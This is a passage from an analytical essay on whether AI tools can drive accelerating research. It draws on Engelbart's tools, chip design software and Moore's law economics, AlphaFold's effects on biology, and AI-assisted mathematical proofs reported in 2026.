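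For tools, the corresponding number is the size of each gain as a share of the gain that led to it. Suppose a new tool makes a team 10 percent more productive, and this share is a tenth. The faster team then produces tools that add 1 percent, the next round adds 0.1 percent, and so on. The total comes to about 11 percent, however many rounds there are. The table shows the results for other shares, including the half in Chalmers's example, when each gain compounds on the ones before it.

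| Share that returns | Successive gains | Productivity after 10 rounds | Eventual limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10%, 1%, 0.1% | 1.11 times | 1.11 times |
| 0.5 | 10%, 5%, 2.5% | 1.21 times | 1.21 times |
| 0.9 | 10%, 9%, 8.1% | 1.88 times | 2.65 times |
| 1 | 10%, 10%, 10% | 2.59 times | none |
| 1.1 | 10%, 11%, 12.1% | 4.36 times | none |

A share of 0.9 looks much like a share of 1 for the first few rounds, although 0.9 leads to a one-time speed-up, while 1 leads to a speed-up that never stops.

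If each round of tool improvement makes workers 10 percent more productive and takes a year, the growth rate stays at 10 percent a year. But faster workers might also finish each round sooner, as in Chalmers's speed explosion. If the first round takes a year and every later round requires the same amount of work, infinitely many rounds fit into 11 years, and the formula has a finite-time singularity. A real team gets less of this speed-up the more of each round it spends on things that better tools don't speed up, such as waiting for users to learn a new system.

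The comparison with uranium is loose, as Yudkowsky acknowledged. Each neutron does the same thing as the last, but people can make a given improvement to a program only once, so the share that returns will probably change from one round to the next.

### What decides how much comes back

The returning share depends first on how much of the inventor's work the tool affects. This limits the gain, as it did for Licklider. If rearranging text takes up a fifth of an inventor's time, doing it instantly would make the inventor only 25 percent faster. The loop can continue past that point only if the next tool helps with another part of the job, which Engelbart hoped would keep happening.

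How much a team gains from improving its own tools also depends on how much of the progress it relies on is its own. If UberTool makes 1 percent of the progress it uses and buys or borrows the rest, becoming 50 percent better at making tools speeds up its overall progress by only 0.5 percent. Yudkowsky thought this alone would have stopped Engelbart from becoming an UberTool, because computer hardware and software needed the labour of thousands or millions of engineers elsewhere.

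People also have to use the gain to build more tools. An office worker who finishes early usually does more office work. Yudkowsky added that companies and universities routinely tolerate obstacles that reduce their scientists' potential by more than 10 percent, so a gain of half a percent is easily lost. Engelbart's laboratory deliberately put its gains into building more tools, until its sponsors wanted something else in return for their funding.

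Finally, the easy improvements run out. Engelbart advised taking the quickest gains first so that they could help with the slower ones. This is good advice, but it leaves the hardest problems for later rounds, when the team most needs large gains to keep the loop going.

Removing people from the process does not solve these problems by itself. Yudkowsky gave the example of an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster. If it speeds itself up by 20 percent and uses the extra speed to search for more improvements, it might reach 24 percent, then 24.8, but it never passes 25. He also described EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat built around 1980s ideas of rules of thumb. It could rewrite its own rules, including its rules for rewriting rules, but it still ran out of useful improvements, even with Lenat helping it choose among them. So a machine that designs its own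 improvements can also have a low returning share. In *New report*, which announced a 2013 paper, Yudkowsky called the returns on this kind of reinvestment the key issue for Good's intelligence explosion.

### Was computing as a whole the UberTool?

Some readers of the debate replied that UberTool had succeeded and that Hanson was looking for it in the wrong place. Engelbart's team was a tiny part of a worldwide effort that produced personal computers, the internet and search engines. People used all of these technologies to build the next generation of them. One reader doubted that chipmakers could have kept up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, without the computers they already had.

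This reply answers one of Yudkowsky's objections well. The world produces all the progress it uses, whereas a laboratory may produce only 1 percent, so no part of the feedback loop lies outside the world. The reply also answers Hanson's objection, because the whole world is a large enough community to find thousands of small insights.

Yudkowsky agreed that computer mice had taken over the world, but described this as a broad, slow cascade that blended into ordinary economic growth. He wanted to keep the word "foom" for changes that are very fast relative to the people watching. Another reader pointed out that, by this definition, anyone who is part of the acceleration will always see the foom as somewhat further ahead.

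That is a fair point about the word, but the growth rate is the same for every observer. A worldwide loop with a returning share well above 1 should have made the world economy grow faster and faster as computers spread. Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky thought this had happened by 2008. Computing may well have kept growth from slowing, which would be a large achievement when ideas are getting harder to find, but the returning share would still be around 1 or below.

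### Vinge's easier road

Engelbart's tools did not change the inventor's brain, but Vinge thought that a closer partnership with computers might. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he borrowed the term "intelligence amplification" for a route to superhuman intelligence that he thought was very likely much easier than AI alone. An AI project has to work out what intelligence is and then build all of it, whereas a project that starts from people can build on brains in which evolution has already solved the hardest problems.

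Vinge thought that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get top marks on any written intelligence test. He proposed letting human-computer teams enter chess tournaments, and designing software for group work that would treat a team as a combined organism. He had the highest hopes for the internet, which he thought might bring about the Singularity before anything else did. He suggested that computer systems in 1993 would have collapsed under their own complexity if administrators had not been able to ask for help on Usenet, a worldwide network of discussion groups.

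These examples make a reasonable case that people and computers together can do things that neither could do alone, but they are weaker evidence for acceleration. A chess team that beats every person and every program doesn't become a better team by winning, unless its members also learn to write better chess programs. Usenet comes closer to acceleration, since it helped people maintain the computers it ran on. But it did so by connecting ordinary minds, and it has the same limits as the rest of computing.

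Vinge's more radical proposals would change the inventors themselves. He discussed connecting computers directly to nerves, and estimated that a link to the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second. If such links made people better at designing links, research could accelerate without AI designing its own successor. Vinge's best hope was that people would "become their own successors". But this acceleration would closely resemble Good's explosion, with an enhanced person in place of the machine, so it would not show that better tools are enough when researchers' own abilities stay the same.

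Vinge was not sure this route was safer than AI. One of his reviewers warned that it could create a sinister elite, and Vinge thought that a mind built from scratch might be kinder than one descended from competitive animals. He expected that adding a high-bandwidth connection to an adult brain would be extremely difficult, and suggested experiments on animal embryos, whose brains could grow around the hardware. If this were done with human embryos, progress might be slow, because each round of improvement would have to wait for a child to grow up.

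## Chip design software: computers that help design computers

Engelbart's loop ran for only a few years in a small laboratory, but the chip industry has run a similar one worldwide since the 1970s. Engineers design each generation of chips with software that runs on earlier ones. This loop is easier to judge than Engelbart's because economists have measured how much research the industry paid for and how fast its chips improved.

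### From hand-cut film to software

Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, had about 2,300 transistors, the tiny switches that a chip computes with. People drew its layout by hand at many times the final size, cut the pattern into sheets of red film, and checked the sheets by eye. The factory then shrank the pattern photographically. At ten seconds per transistor, one person could have checked a 4004 in a working day. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip that Merritt's *Silicon Volley* compares to a well-planned metropolis, has tens of billions of transistors. Checking just 20 billion at the same speed would take more than 6,000 years.

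Software took over this work in stages, beginning with some of the checking. SPICE, a 1973 program from the University of California, Berkeley, calculated the voltages and currents in a circuit before anyone built it. Other programs of the 1970s let engineers draw layouts on a screen and flagged wires that were too close together for the factory to keep apart.

During the 1980s, software began doing much of the layout as well. A placement program puts connected parts near each other where possible, and a routing program then finds paths for the wires. Nobody could try every arrangement, so a typical placement program starts with a rough one, makes small changes, and mostly keeps those that shorten the wires.

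Logic synthesis became practical later in the decade. Before that, engineers chose most of a chip's logic gates themselves (a gate is a small group of transistors that performs an operation such as AND or OR). Now they could describe what a circuit should do in something much like a programming language, and software would find a network of gates that did it, so a few lines could replace thousands of hand-picked gates.

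In 1994, a mathematician noticed that Intel's Pentium processor got some divisions wrong, a mistake that cost Intel $475 million. Chipmakers then made more use of formal verification, in which software proves mathematically that a circuit matches its specification.

Engineers kept the decisions about what to build and what counted as good enough:

| Step | What software came to do | What engineers decided |
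|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Simulate how a proposed chip would perform | What the chip is for and how to divide it into blocks |
| Logic | Turn a description into a network of gates | What each block should do |
| Layout | Place the gates and route the wires | The overall floor plan, and how much speed to give up for lower power or a smaller chip |
| Checking | Simulate the design and prove some of its properties | What counts as correct, and when to send the design to the factory |

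All of this takes a great deal of computing, which created a feedback loop. Better chips ran the larger searches and simulations that engineers needed to design chips with still more transistors. But people, rather than the software itself, wrote each new version of the software, usually at companies that specialised in it.

Vinge's worry that chip design would become too complex for people by the early 2000s was reasonable. In the late 1990s SEMATECH, an American chip industry consortium, warned that the number of transistors on a chip was growing by 58 percent a year, while the number a designer could handle was growing by only 21 percent. At those rates, design teams would have had to double about every two and a half years. Engineers got around much of the problem by reusing finished blocks from one chip to the next, and transistor counts kept rising. Processor clock speeds did level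 off in the mid-2000s, but mainly because of heat, not design complexity.

### Eighteen times the research for the same pace

Moore's law held for decades, but it became steadily more expensive to maintain. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, found that doubling the density of chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. (Jones is the economist whose 1995 equation describes diminishing returns to research.)

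Bloom and colleagues explained the calculation in a 2017 working paper. It rests on a simple identity:

growth rate = research productivity × research effort

A doubling every two years is a growth rate of about 35 percent a year, compounded continuously, and the economists treat it as constant from 1971 to 2014. To measure research effort, they added up the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 makers of chip equipment, then divided the total by the wages of highly educated workers. The result is the number of researchers the money could have hired, although some of it was spent on equipment. This number rose 18-fold while the growth rate stayed the same, so research productivity must have fallen by a factor of 18, or 6.8 percent a year. If productivity had held steady, chips would have been improving 18 times as fast in 2014 as in 1971.

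The factor of 18 depends on which research counts, but every version shows a large fall in productivity. When the economists used patents to estimate how much of each company's research was about semiconductors, the factor fell to 8. A broader measure gave 26. For Intel alone it was 347, probably because Intel did only 0.4 percent of the industry's research in 1971.

The measured fall in research productivity already includes the effect of design software. If better software let each engineer do more, productivity would have fallen even faster without it. The tools may therefore have helped, but not enough to keep up with the growing difficulty of the work.

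Chip density doubled about 21.5 times in those 43 years while research effort rose 18-fold, so each doubling took roughly 14 percent more effort than the one before. For the growth rate to rise with a fixed number of researchers, each doubling would have had to bring tools that raised their productivity by more than about 14 percent, on top of the help that tools already gave. That is well below the 41 percent that Kremer's estimates imply for technology in general, but the chip industry still did not reach it.

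The same figures suggest how much chip density would have risen if research effort had stayed at its 1971 level. If productivity depends only on how dense chips already are, and twice the effort gives twice the progress, density would have risen about 1,100-fold by 2014, compared with an actual increase of about three million-fold. People with improving tools could still have achieved this enormous increase without any growth in research effort, but progress would have slowed throughout, from 35 percent a year to 9 percent. By 2014, a doubling would have taken nearly eight years.

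There are two reasons to be careful with this case. First, transistor counts may miss much of what design software contributed, because packing more transistors onto a chip depends heavily on manufacturing, while the software mostly helps engineers use them. Second, as Bloom and colleagues point out, people in the industry often treated Moore's law as a target. Companies may have paid for only as much research as they needed to stay on schedule, in which case the steady growth rate was partly a choice. Even so, they did not choose the rising cost of staying on schedule.

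The pattern also appears outside the chip industry. Economists have wondered whether research as a whole could stay equally productive even as each product gets harder to improve, because people keep inventing new kinds of product. Bloom and colleagues checked this for the US economy and found that research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41.

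### Is science already a self-improving system?

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras software for building neural networks, thinks all self-improving systems behave roughly like this. In *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), he argued that scientific progress is linear even though the number of scientists grows exponentially. In a 2017 essay, he used this claim to argue against Good's intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky answered that essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he works.

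Chollet's argument goes roughly like this:

1. People solve problems mainly with tools that they share, such as books, computers and mathematics. Their brains are only one part of a larger system.
2. This system already improves itself, because people use its tools to make better ones. Science is perhaps the closest thing to a self-improving AI that anyone can observe.
3. Its progress is roughly linear. Physics advanced about as much from 1950 to 2000 as from 1900 to 1950.
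4. The reason is that improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck. Larger fields are harder to coordinate, for example, and scientists need longer training as knowledge grows.
5. A better brain, including an artificial one, would be one more improved part, so it would not cause an explosion.

In AI Podcast Clips' *François Chollet*, Chollet says that people can "absolutely accelerate any problem-solving process", but that another part of the system then holds it back.

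Yudkowsky replied that world GDP plainly refutes the idea that self-improving systems grow linearly. This part of the dispute may be mostly about how growth is measured. Bloom and colleagues define an idea as something that improves a technology by a fixed percentage, so a constant flow of ideas produces exponential growth. Under Moore's law, the number of doublings grows linearly while the number of transistors grows exponentially. The growth rate doesn't rise by either measure, and Yudkowsky broadly agreed with Chollet about the recent pace of science.

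They disagree much more about the cause. Chollet wrote that brains "were never a significant bottleneck" in designing AI. Yudkowsky found this startling. He guessed that giving today's AI researchers computers a thousand times faster might speed up progress by a factor of 5 at most, while making the researchers themselves think a thousand times faster, with ordinary computers, might speed it up by a factor of 50. The gap between these guesses illustrates the difference between assisted research and Good's explosion. Yudkowsky expects bottlenecks to greatly reduce the gain in either case, and to reduce it much more when only the tools improve.

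The chip industry's record supports Yudkowsky on this point. Companies would hardly have paid for 18 times as much research unless human thinking had been limiting their progress, even allowing for the share spent on equipment.

Yudkowsky blamed the slow pace of science partly on bureaucracy and partly on human biology. Every new scientist has to learn the field from scratch, whereas an AI could copy what another AI knows. He also pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a program that surpassed all human knowledge of the board game Go in three days by playing against itself. This is good evidence that machines aren't limited to what humans have achieved over centuries, but it is weaker evidence about research, because a program can play millions of games of Go without waiting for anything outside the computer. An AI that had to wait for a chip factory would still face Chollet's bottlenecks.

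So the history of science and chips supports Chollet's argument well for loops that include people. It is much weaker evidence about what would happen if people were no longer needed, because it includes no loop that ran without them.

### AI joins the design tools

Chip designers now use AI in most steps of their work. *AI Reinvents Chip Design*, in Communications of the ACM, lists conceptual design, transistor models, simulation, verification and testing among the uses of AI.

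One of the best-known examples is AlphaChip, which Google researchers described in *Nature* in 2021. It learns by trial and error to arrange the large blocks of a chip, and is scored higher for short wires and uncrowded layouts. The researchers reported that in under six hours it produced layouts at least as good as those that took engineers months. Google has used it for several generations of its own AI chips. A group at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the method in 2023 and found that older software often did as well or better. Google replied that the group had not first trained the system on earlier chips, which AlphaChip needs to work well.

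Even by Google's account, AlphaChip is a specialized tool. It can help engineers design a chip that trains a better language model, but that model does not make AlphaChip better at placing blocks.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, comes closer to a loop. Language models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score each version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) mentions that AlphaEvolve found improvements that cut a language model's training time by 1 percent. That model was a Gemini model, and AlphaEvolve itself runs on Gemini models, so AI sped up the training of later AI. AlphaEvolve also simplified an arithmetic circuit for one of Google's future chips. But a 1 percent cut saves one day in a hundred-day training run, and people still had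 to choose the problems and write the tests.

The results of 2026 are larger. In June, OpenAI (2026) announced Jalapeño, its first chip for running language models. The company said its own models had sped up parts of the work, and that the chip went from initial design to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory, in nine months. It believes no advanced chip of this kind has been developed faster. In *OpenAI Jalapeño*, Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) count from when OpenAI began hiring the team and get about 16 months, which they also call extremely fast.

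It is hard to know how much of this speed came from AI. OpenAI also credits the close cooperation between its hardware and software engineers and the experience of its partner Broadcom, and nobody designed the same chip without AI for comparison. In Briefly's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations*, Brockman, OpenAI's president, says that the models took components that people had already optimised and found improvements that would have taken human designers weeks. That seems to have saved time on work that engineers already knew how to do.

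AI also helped program the finished chip. According to OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), AI-written code for selected parts of one language model ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code by human experts. On three publicly available models, Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as the systems OpenAI compared it with, though most of that gain presumably comes from designing the chip solely for AI inference.

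In November, OpenAI described similar work with the chipmaker AMD in *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*. *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* (Ferreira, 2026) reports the main result, a 14 percent improvement in power, performance and area (PPA), which chip designers usually trade against each other. Under Moore's law, chip density rose by 14 percent about every four and a half months, so the gain is useful but not out of line with the industry's past progress. However, PPA and density are different measures, and design gains come on top of any improvements in manufacturing.

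Ferreira also reports that the work cut a year of chip development to less than five months. If all chip research sped up that much, by a factor of at least 2.4, it would replace about 13 years of growth in research effort at the rate Bloom and colleagues found. This speed-up would be very large, but it would happen only once unless the AI kept improving.

### Is an AI that improves its own chips designing its successor?

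It contributes in one sense. OpenAI wrote in its June announcement that the models it serves to users "are helping improve the infrastructure used to run future models". Ord's broad definition of recursive self-improvement would include this.

But a better chip runs the same model faster or more cheaply without making it any cleverer. Good's argument requires a machine that "improves the intelligence that does the improving", in Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's words, which Vinding quotes in *When Machines Improve Machines*. Jalapeño does this only indirectly. OpenAI did not design it for training new models, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026), but cheaper computing could still let OpenAI run more AI agents on research, or let each one work for longer. OpenAI also describes a loop that includes its customers, in which better chips lead to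 better products, which bring in money for the next chips.

People also made most of the important decisions, so this is assisted research. OpenAI's engineers planned the chip around the models they expected to run, Broadcom turned the plan into silicon, and Celestica worked on the boards and racks. OpenAI has gone further by testing whether its models can take a specification and design a RISC-V core, a processor that follows an open standard. If that works well, software will have taken over most of the work in the middle of the table above, but people will still write the specification.

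Even if AI did all of the design work, the time needed to make the chips would limit Chalmers's speed explosion, in which each chip runs the designers of the next one faster. Shan and colleagues date the start of the project to the middle of 2024, which puts tape-out in about the autumn of 2025, and OpenAI plans to start using Jalapeño by the end of 2026. That is nine months of design followed by more than a year of manufacturing, testing and preparation. If the design had taken no time, the whole process would have been less than twice as fast.

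OpenAI's second chip was already deep in development in August 2026, before its first had gone into regular service. Overlapping the generations brings out new chips more often, but it means the first can do little to help design the second. Better software doesn't have to be manufactured, so even AlphaEvolve's 1 percent gain could be put to use much sooner than a better chip.

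## Protein structures and mathematics: AI tools outside AI research

AI has also sped up research in fields whose results do little to improve AI. Knowing a protein's shape helps biologists do more biology, but it rarely helps engineers build a better AI model. These fields therefore show fairly clearly how AI tools affect research when very little of that research improves the tools.

### What AlphaFold replaced

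A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from DNA, but the shape is much harder to find. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, estimate that solving one structure by experiment takes months to years and may cost $100,000 or more. In the most common method, x-ray crystallography, researchers grow crystals of the protein, fire x-rays at them, and work out the protein's shape from the resulting pattern. In about 50 years they solved the structures of some 130,000 different proteins, less than 0.1 percent of those whose amino acid order they knew.

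AlphaFold 2, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. It compares the sequence with related ones from many other organisms to infer which amino acids are likely to sit close together. Since 1994, computational biologists have tested such programs in a contest every two years, using structures that experimenters have solved but not yet published. The winners' average scores rarely passed 40 out of 100 until 2016. DeepMind's first version scored nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 scored nearly 90 in 2020, about the level at which the judges considered a prediction as good as an experiment.

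In July 2021 DeepMind released AlphaFold 2 and 365,000 predicted protein structures for free. A year later the company had published more than 200 million structures, covering nearly every known protein. Experimenters had solved about one 1,500th as many in half a century. If a lack of structures had been the only thing holding biologists back, their research should have sped up enormously.

### What still needs a laboratory

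Hill and Stein first checked whether experimenters had stopped solving structures. They counted 61,638 structures that researchers added to the Protein Data Bank, the main public archive, between 2017 and early 2024. The rate of additions hardly changed after AlphaFold's release, and if anything rose slightly. More than 60 percent of the structures near the end of this period came from data collected after the release, so researchers weren't just finishing old projects. They also showed little sign of moving to proteins that AlphaFold predicts badly.

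Scientists still pay $100,000 for an experimental protein structure, even though AlphaFold provides predicted structures free. Some specialists may prefer the work they trained for, but leading journals have kept publishing experimental structures at a similar rate, which suggests that other scientists still want them. One reason is accuracy. Hill and Stein cite a comparison of about 100 predictions with experiments, in which roughly 10 percent of the amino acids that AlphaFold placed "very confidently" were meaningfully out of place. AlphaFold also usually predicts a protein's default shape, while a biologist may need to know its shape when a particular drug is attached.

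AlphaFold replaced part of the experimenters' work. To interpret x-ray data quickly, they normally start from the known structure of a similar protein. Before AlphaFold, they used this shortcut about 40 percentage points less often when nobody had solved a similar protein than when somebody had. They soon found that they could start from a predicted structure instead, and the gap fell below ten points. This must have saved them a lot of work, but they did not produce noticeably more structures, presumably because growing the crystals and collecting the data took about as long as before.

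### Did the rest of biology speed up?

Most biologists don't solve protein structures, but many use them to study something else. To see whether AlphaFold affected this wider research, Hill and Stein followed 546,646 proteins from 2017 to 2024. About 8 percent already had an experimental structure, so AlphaFold added little to what biologists knew about them. For most of the others, it provided the first structure. The economists compared how fast the number of papers on each group grew, leaving out papers that reported structures.

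Research on the previously unsolved proteins rose by 16 to 25 percent relative to research on the solved ones, and by 35 to 40 percent by 2024. Papers about unsolved proteins were also about 50 percent more likely to cite AlphaFold, which supports the idea that AlphaFold caused the increase. DeepMind made no predictions for proteins with fewer than 15 amino acids, so the economists also compared proteins just above and just below this cutoff. Research grew faster on those above it, but the estimate for 2024 ranges from twofold to 200-fold, so the size of the effect remains very uncertain.

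One example comes from Andrea Pauli's laboratory, which studies how sperm and egg cells fuse in zebrafish. The team had found a protein on the egg that was essential for fertilisation, but did not know how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold predicted the structure of Tmem81, a protein that nobody had known was involved in reproduction. This helped the team guess that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins recognise the egg together, which they then ran experiments to confirm.

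The main result is relative, so it would show an increase for unsolved proteins even if biologists had written exactly as many papers as before but chosen different proteins. It is good evidence that AlphaFold changed what biologists study, but it doesn't show whether they made more progress overall.

Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, found a similar change of direction among experimenters. Using 245,396 structures in the Protein Data Bank, they showed that a long decline in the study of novel proteins stopped after AlphaFold 2 came out.

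The evidence is weaker for medicine. Hill and Stein counted tests of whether a possible drug attaches to a given protein, an early step in drug development. They found no clear increase for the previously unsolved proteins, although the estimate is imprecise and drug companies don't publish many of their tests. A structure may not be much use to a drug company until biologists know what the protein does and whether it matters in a disease. Innovation Growth Lab (2025) analysed five million publications, patents and other records, and likewise reports more exploration but only a "moderate and mixed impact" on applied work. Google DeepMind supported that study, so bias in the sponsor's favour is unlikely to explain the lukewarm result.

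Innovation Growth Lab also found more experimental work on structures in research linked to AlphaFold, which seems to conflict with Hill and Stein's flat totals. Hill and Stein cite evidence that the most productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt AlphaFold, which could explain the difference.

Drug development typically takes 10 to 15 years and includes animal studies and clinical trials. Suppose it takes 12 years, one of which is spent finding the target protein's structure. Predicting the structure instantly would then make the whole process only about 9 percent faster. AlphaFold may help with other steps too, but it cannot shorten a clinical trial.

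### Can a fixed tool do more than give a one-time speed-up?

A tool that stays the same changes only k in the growth equation, so by itself it gives a one-time speed-up. If it doubles k and r is 0.5, the growth rate returns to its old level once A has quadrupled.

The speed-up can look like continuing acceleration for a while, because people take time to learn what a new tool is good for. The shift towards unsolved proteins was larger in 2024 than in the first years after the release, and research on how these proteins relate to disease began to increase noticeably only around 2023. Biologists were just gradually adopting a program that DeepMind had finished in 2020, but someone who measured only those years might conclude that the acceleration was self-reinforcing.

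AlphaFold could do more only if its results led to a better AlphaFold, which is possible in principle. *The Role of AI in Facilitating Interdisciplinary Collaboration* (2025) points out that AlphaFold learned from experimental structures and does less well on parts of proteins unlike any it learned from. Experimenters therefore still have to supply training data, and AlphaFold helps them solve the unfamiliar proteins that would be most useful for training. But they solve structures at about the same rate as before AlphaFold, so this feedback loop can't have added much so far. DeepMind's researchers would also have to design the new version, because AlphaFold predicts protein structures and cannot design software.

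AlphaFold might still start a longer chain of progress, the kind Engelbart hoped for, if it helped biologists invent a different tool that led to another.

### The proofs of 2026

If AI tools can greatly speed up any field outside AI, mathematics should be one of the first. Mathematicians don't have to grow crystals or run clinical trials, and AI companies release better language models for them to use every few months.

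One measure of the change is FrontierMath, a test from the research group Epoch AI whose hardest part, Tier 4, contains research-level problems written by mathematicians. When Tier 4 came out in July 2025, the best AI score was about 5 percent. By September 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent (rounded to 98 in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*). The Chinese technology writer henry (2026) reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* that the model had also solved the last Tier 4 problem no AI had solved before.

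The later score is for a revised version of the test, so the two figures aren't exactly comparable, but the revision could hardly explain such a large difference. We can't calculate a growth rate from them, because scores can't exceed 100 percent and a very good model would now score about the same on Tier 4 as one ten times better. The people who wrote Tier 4's problems also knew the answers in advance. Epoch AI has since introduced a test of problems that nobody has solved. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all still open in August 2026, which AI systems must prove or disprove within a fixed budget.

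AI also helped to settle several of the most famous open problems in mathematics within a few months. The best known is the Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859. Mathematicians have a formula that estimates how many prime numbers there are below any given number, and the hypothesis sets a very tight limit on how far the true count can differ from that estimate. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof found with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) also reports that on the same day Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow. Their result was stronger than one that OpenAI had released in September.

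Three days later, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The problem dates from the late 1970s and concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. Their formulas are the same except that some terms in the determinant have minus signs. Computers can calculate the determinant quickly even for large tables. The new proofs show that there is no comparably quick way to calculate the permanent by addition and multiplication, because the number of steps must grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the table.

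On 4 December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026). The conjecture said, roughly, that any four-dimensional space that can be matched continuously to a sphere can also be matched smoothly, without creases. The model constructed "exotic" spheres that match the ordinary one continuously but not smoothly.

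### Who chose the problems and who checked the proofs

People had posed all of these problems years or decades before any AI worked on them. For the Riemann hypothesis, a person also guided the search. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) recounts that Alpöge had been drawn to the problem since his student days. He started in a simpler mathematical setting and steered the work towards one where two ideas might combine. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. This is assisted research, although Claude did far more than the routine preparation that Licklider wanted to hand over to computers.

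Checking the proof depended much less on people. Alpöge released it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify that each step of a mathematical argument follows from the ones before it. The proof is 17 million lines long, which Williams thinks is probably more than all the Lean code people have ever written. Reading it at one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days, but independent mathematicians confirmed all the steps in a day by running several proof-checking programs. OpenAI's main result on exotic spheres and both proofs of VP ≠ VNP also have Lean versions.

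Experts still have to check that the statement proved in Lean is the Riemann hypothesis, as Yates (2026) explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*. They only need to read the statement and the definitions behind it, which is far less work than reading the proof. The Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, which develop Lean and its main library of mathematics, endorsed the proof the day after Alpöge announced it.

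Mathematics has therefore nearly removed a bottleneck that still limits biology, the need for people to check AI's results. An AI can suggest a thousand proofs, and Lean can reject the wrong ones automatically. AlphaFold's predictions have no equivalent test, because confirming a protein's shape requires an experiment on the protein itself.

The proof is hard to understand. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge tried to produce a version of it that people could read. That version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

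Whether proofs that nobody understands slow mathematics down depends on who does the next piece of work. Mathematicians have usually valued a great proof for its new ideas at least as much as for its conclusion, because they can use the ideas on other problems. A proof they can't understand gives them only the conclusion. If people continue to choose the questions, they may have to wait for a simpler proof, perhaps found with AI's help, before they can use its ideas. If AI systems choose the questions too, they might be able to reuse an argument that no person has followed, but that would no longer be assisted research.

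### Imported acceleration

Mathematics sped up in 2025 and 2026 because AI models kept improving, and mathematicians did very little to improve them. AI companies paid for the computers, collected the data and trained the models, largely for other customers. The acceleration came from outside the field, much as a country without chip factories can get faster computers every year by importing them.

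Suppose that a new AI model comes out each year and doubles the rate at which mathematicians prove theorems. After five years they would be proving them 32 times as fast, and a chart of their output would look like the start of an explosion. If companies then stopped improving the models, the rate would stay at that level for a while, then probably fall as mathematicians used up the problems that the last model could solve. The growth would have come from five one-time speed-ups, each from outside mathematics.

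Some benefits return to the AI companies. Proofs checked by Lean are reliable material for training models to reason, and new mathematics may occasionally suggest a faster algorithm. Famous results also attract customers and investors, much as Good expected the joint achievements of people and machines to attract grants. These effects may be worth a great deal of money, but they probably explain little of the improvement in the models, since knowing that the Riemann hypothesis is true would not make Claude better at mathematics.

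Skill at mathematics also differs from skill at building AI. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compares models on an index that Epoch AI compiles from many tests. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. The gap is small and both models are very strong, but it illustrates Chalmers's point that runaway growth in one ability improves others only as far as they are correlated with it. OpenAI suggested in November 2026 that AI research might soon speed up as mathematics had, but in that case the feedback loop would run through AI research, and mathematics would still depend on AI research for its progress.

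### More papers, but how much more knowledge?

Most fields have nothing like FrontierMath or a list of famous problems to measure progress by, so people often count papers instead. By this measure, science seems to be accelerating. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv, where scientists share papers before journals have reviewed them, received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The first doubling took nearly eight years and the second took about two. Annual growth rose from roughly 10 percent to 40 percent, a superexponential pattern.

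But papers vary in how much knowledge they add, and AI has made them much easier to write. Gault (2026) reports that arXiv's staff complained of "thin papers of narrow scope" and of authors who split one study into several papers. Volunteer moderators have to look at all of them. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a fairly small share of authors were taking up much of the moderators' time with low-quality work, which could delay good papers by days or weeks. The September submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets, or about one for every four or five papers.

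On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited each author to two new submissions a month, with no more than three active at once. Boboris called this a stopgap until arXiv could improve its tools and work out what to expect of authors who use AI. Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The rise isn't very surprising, because a limit of two a month affects only the most prolific authors.

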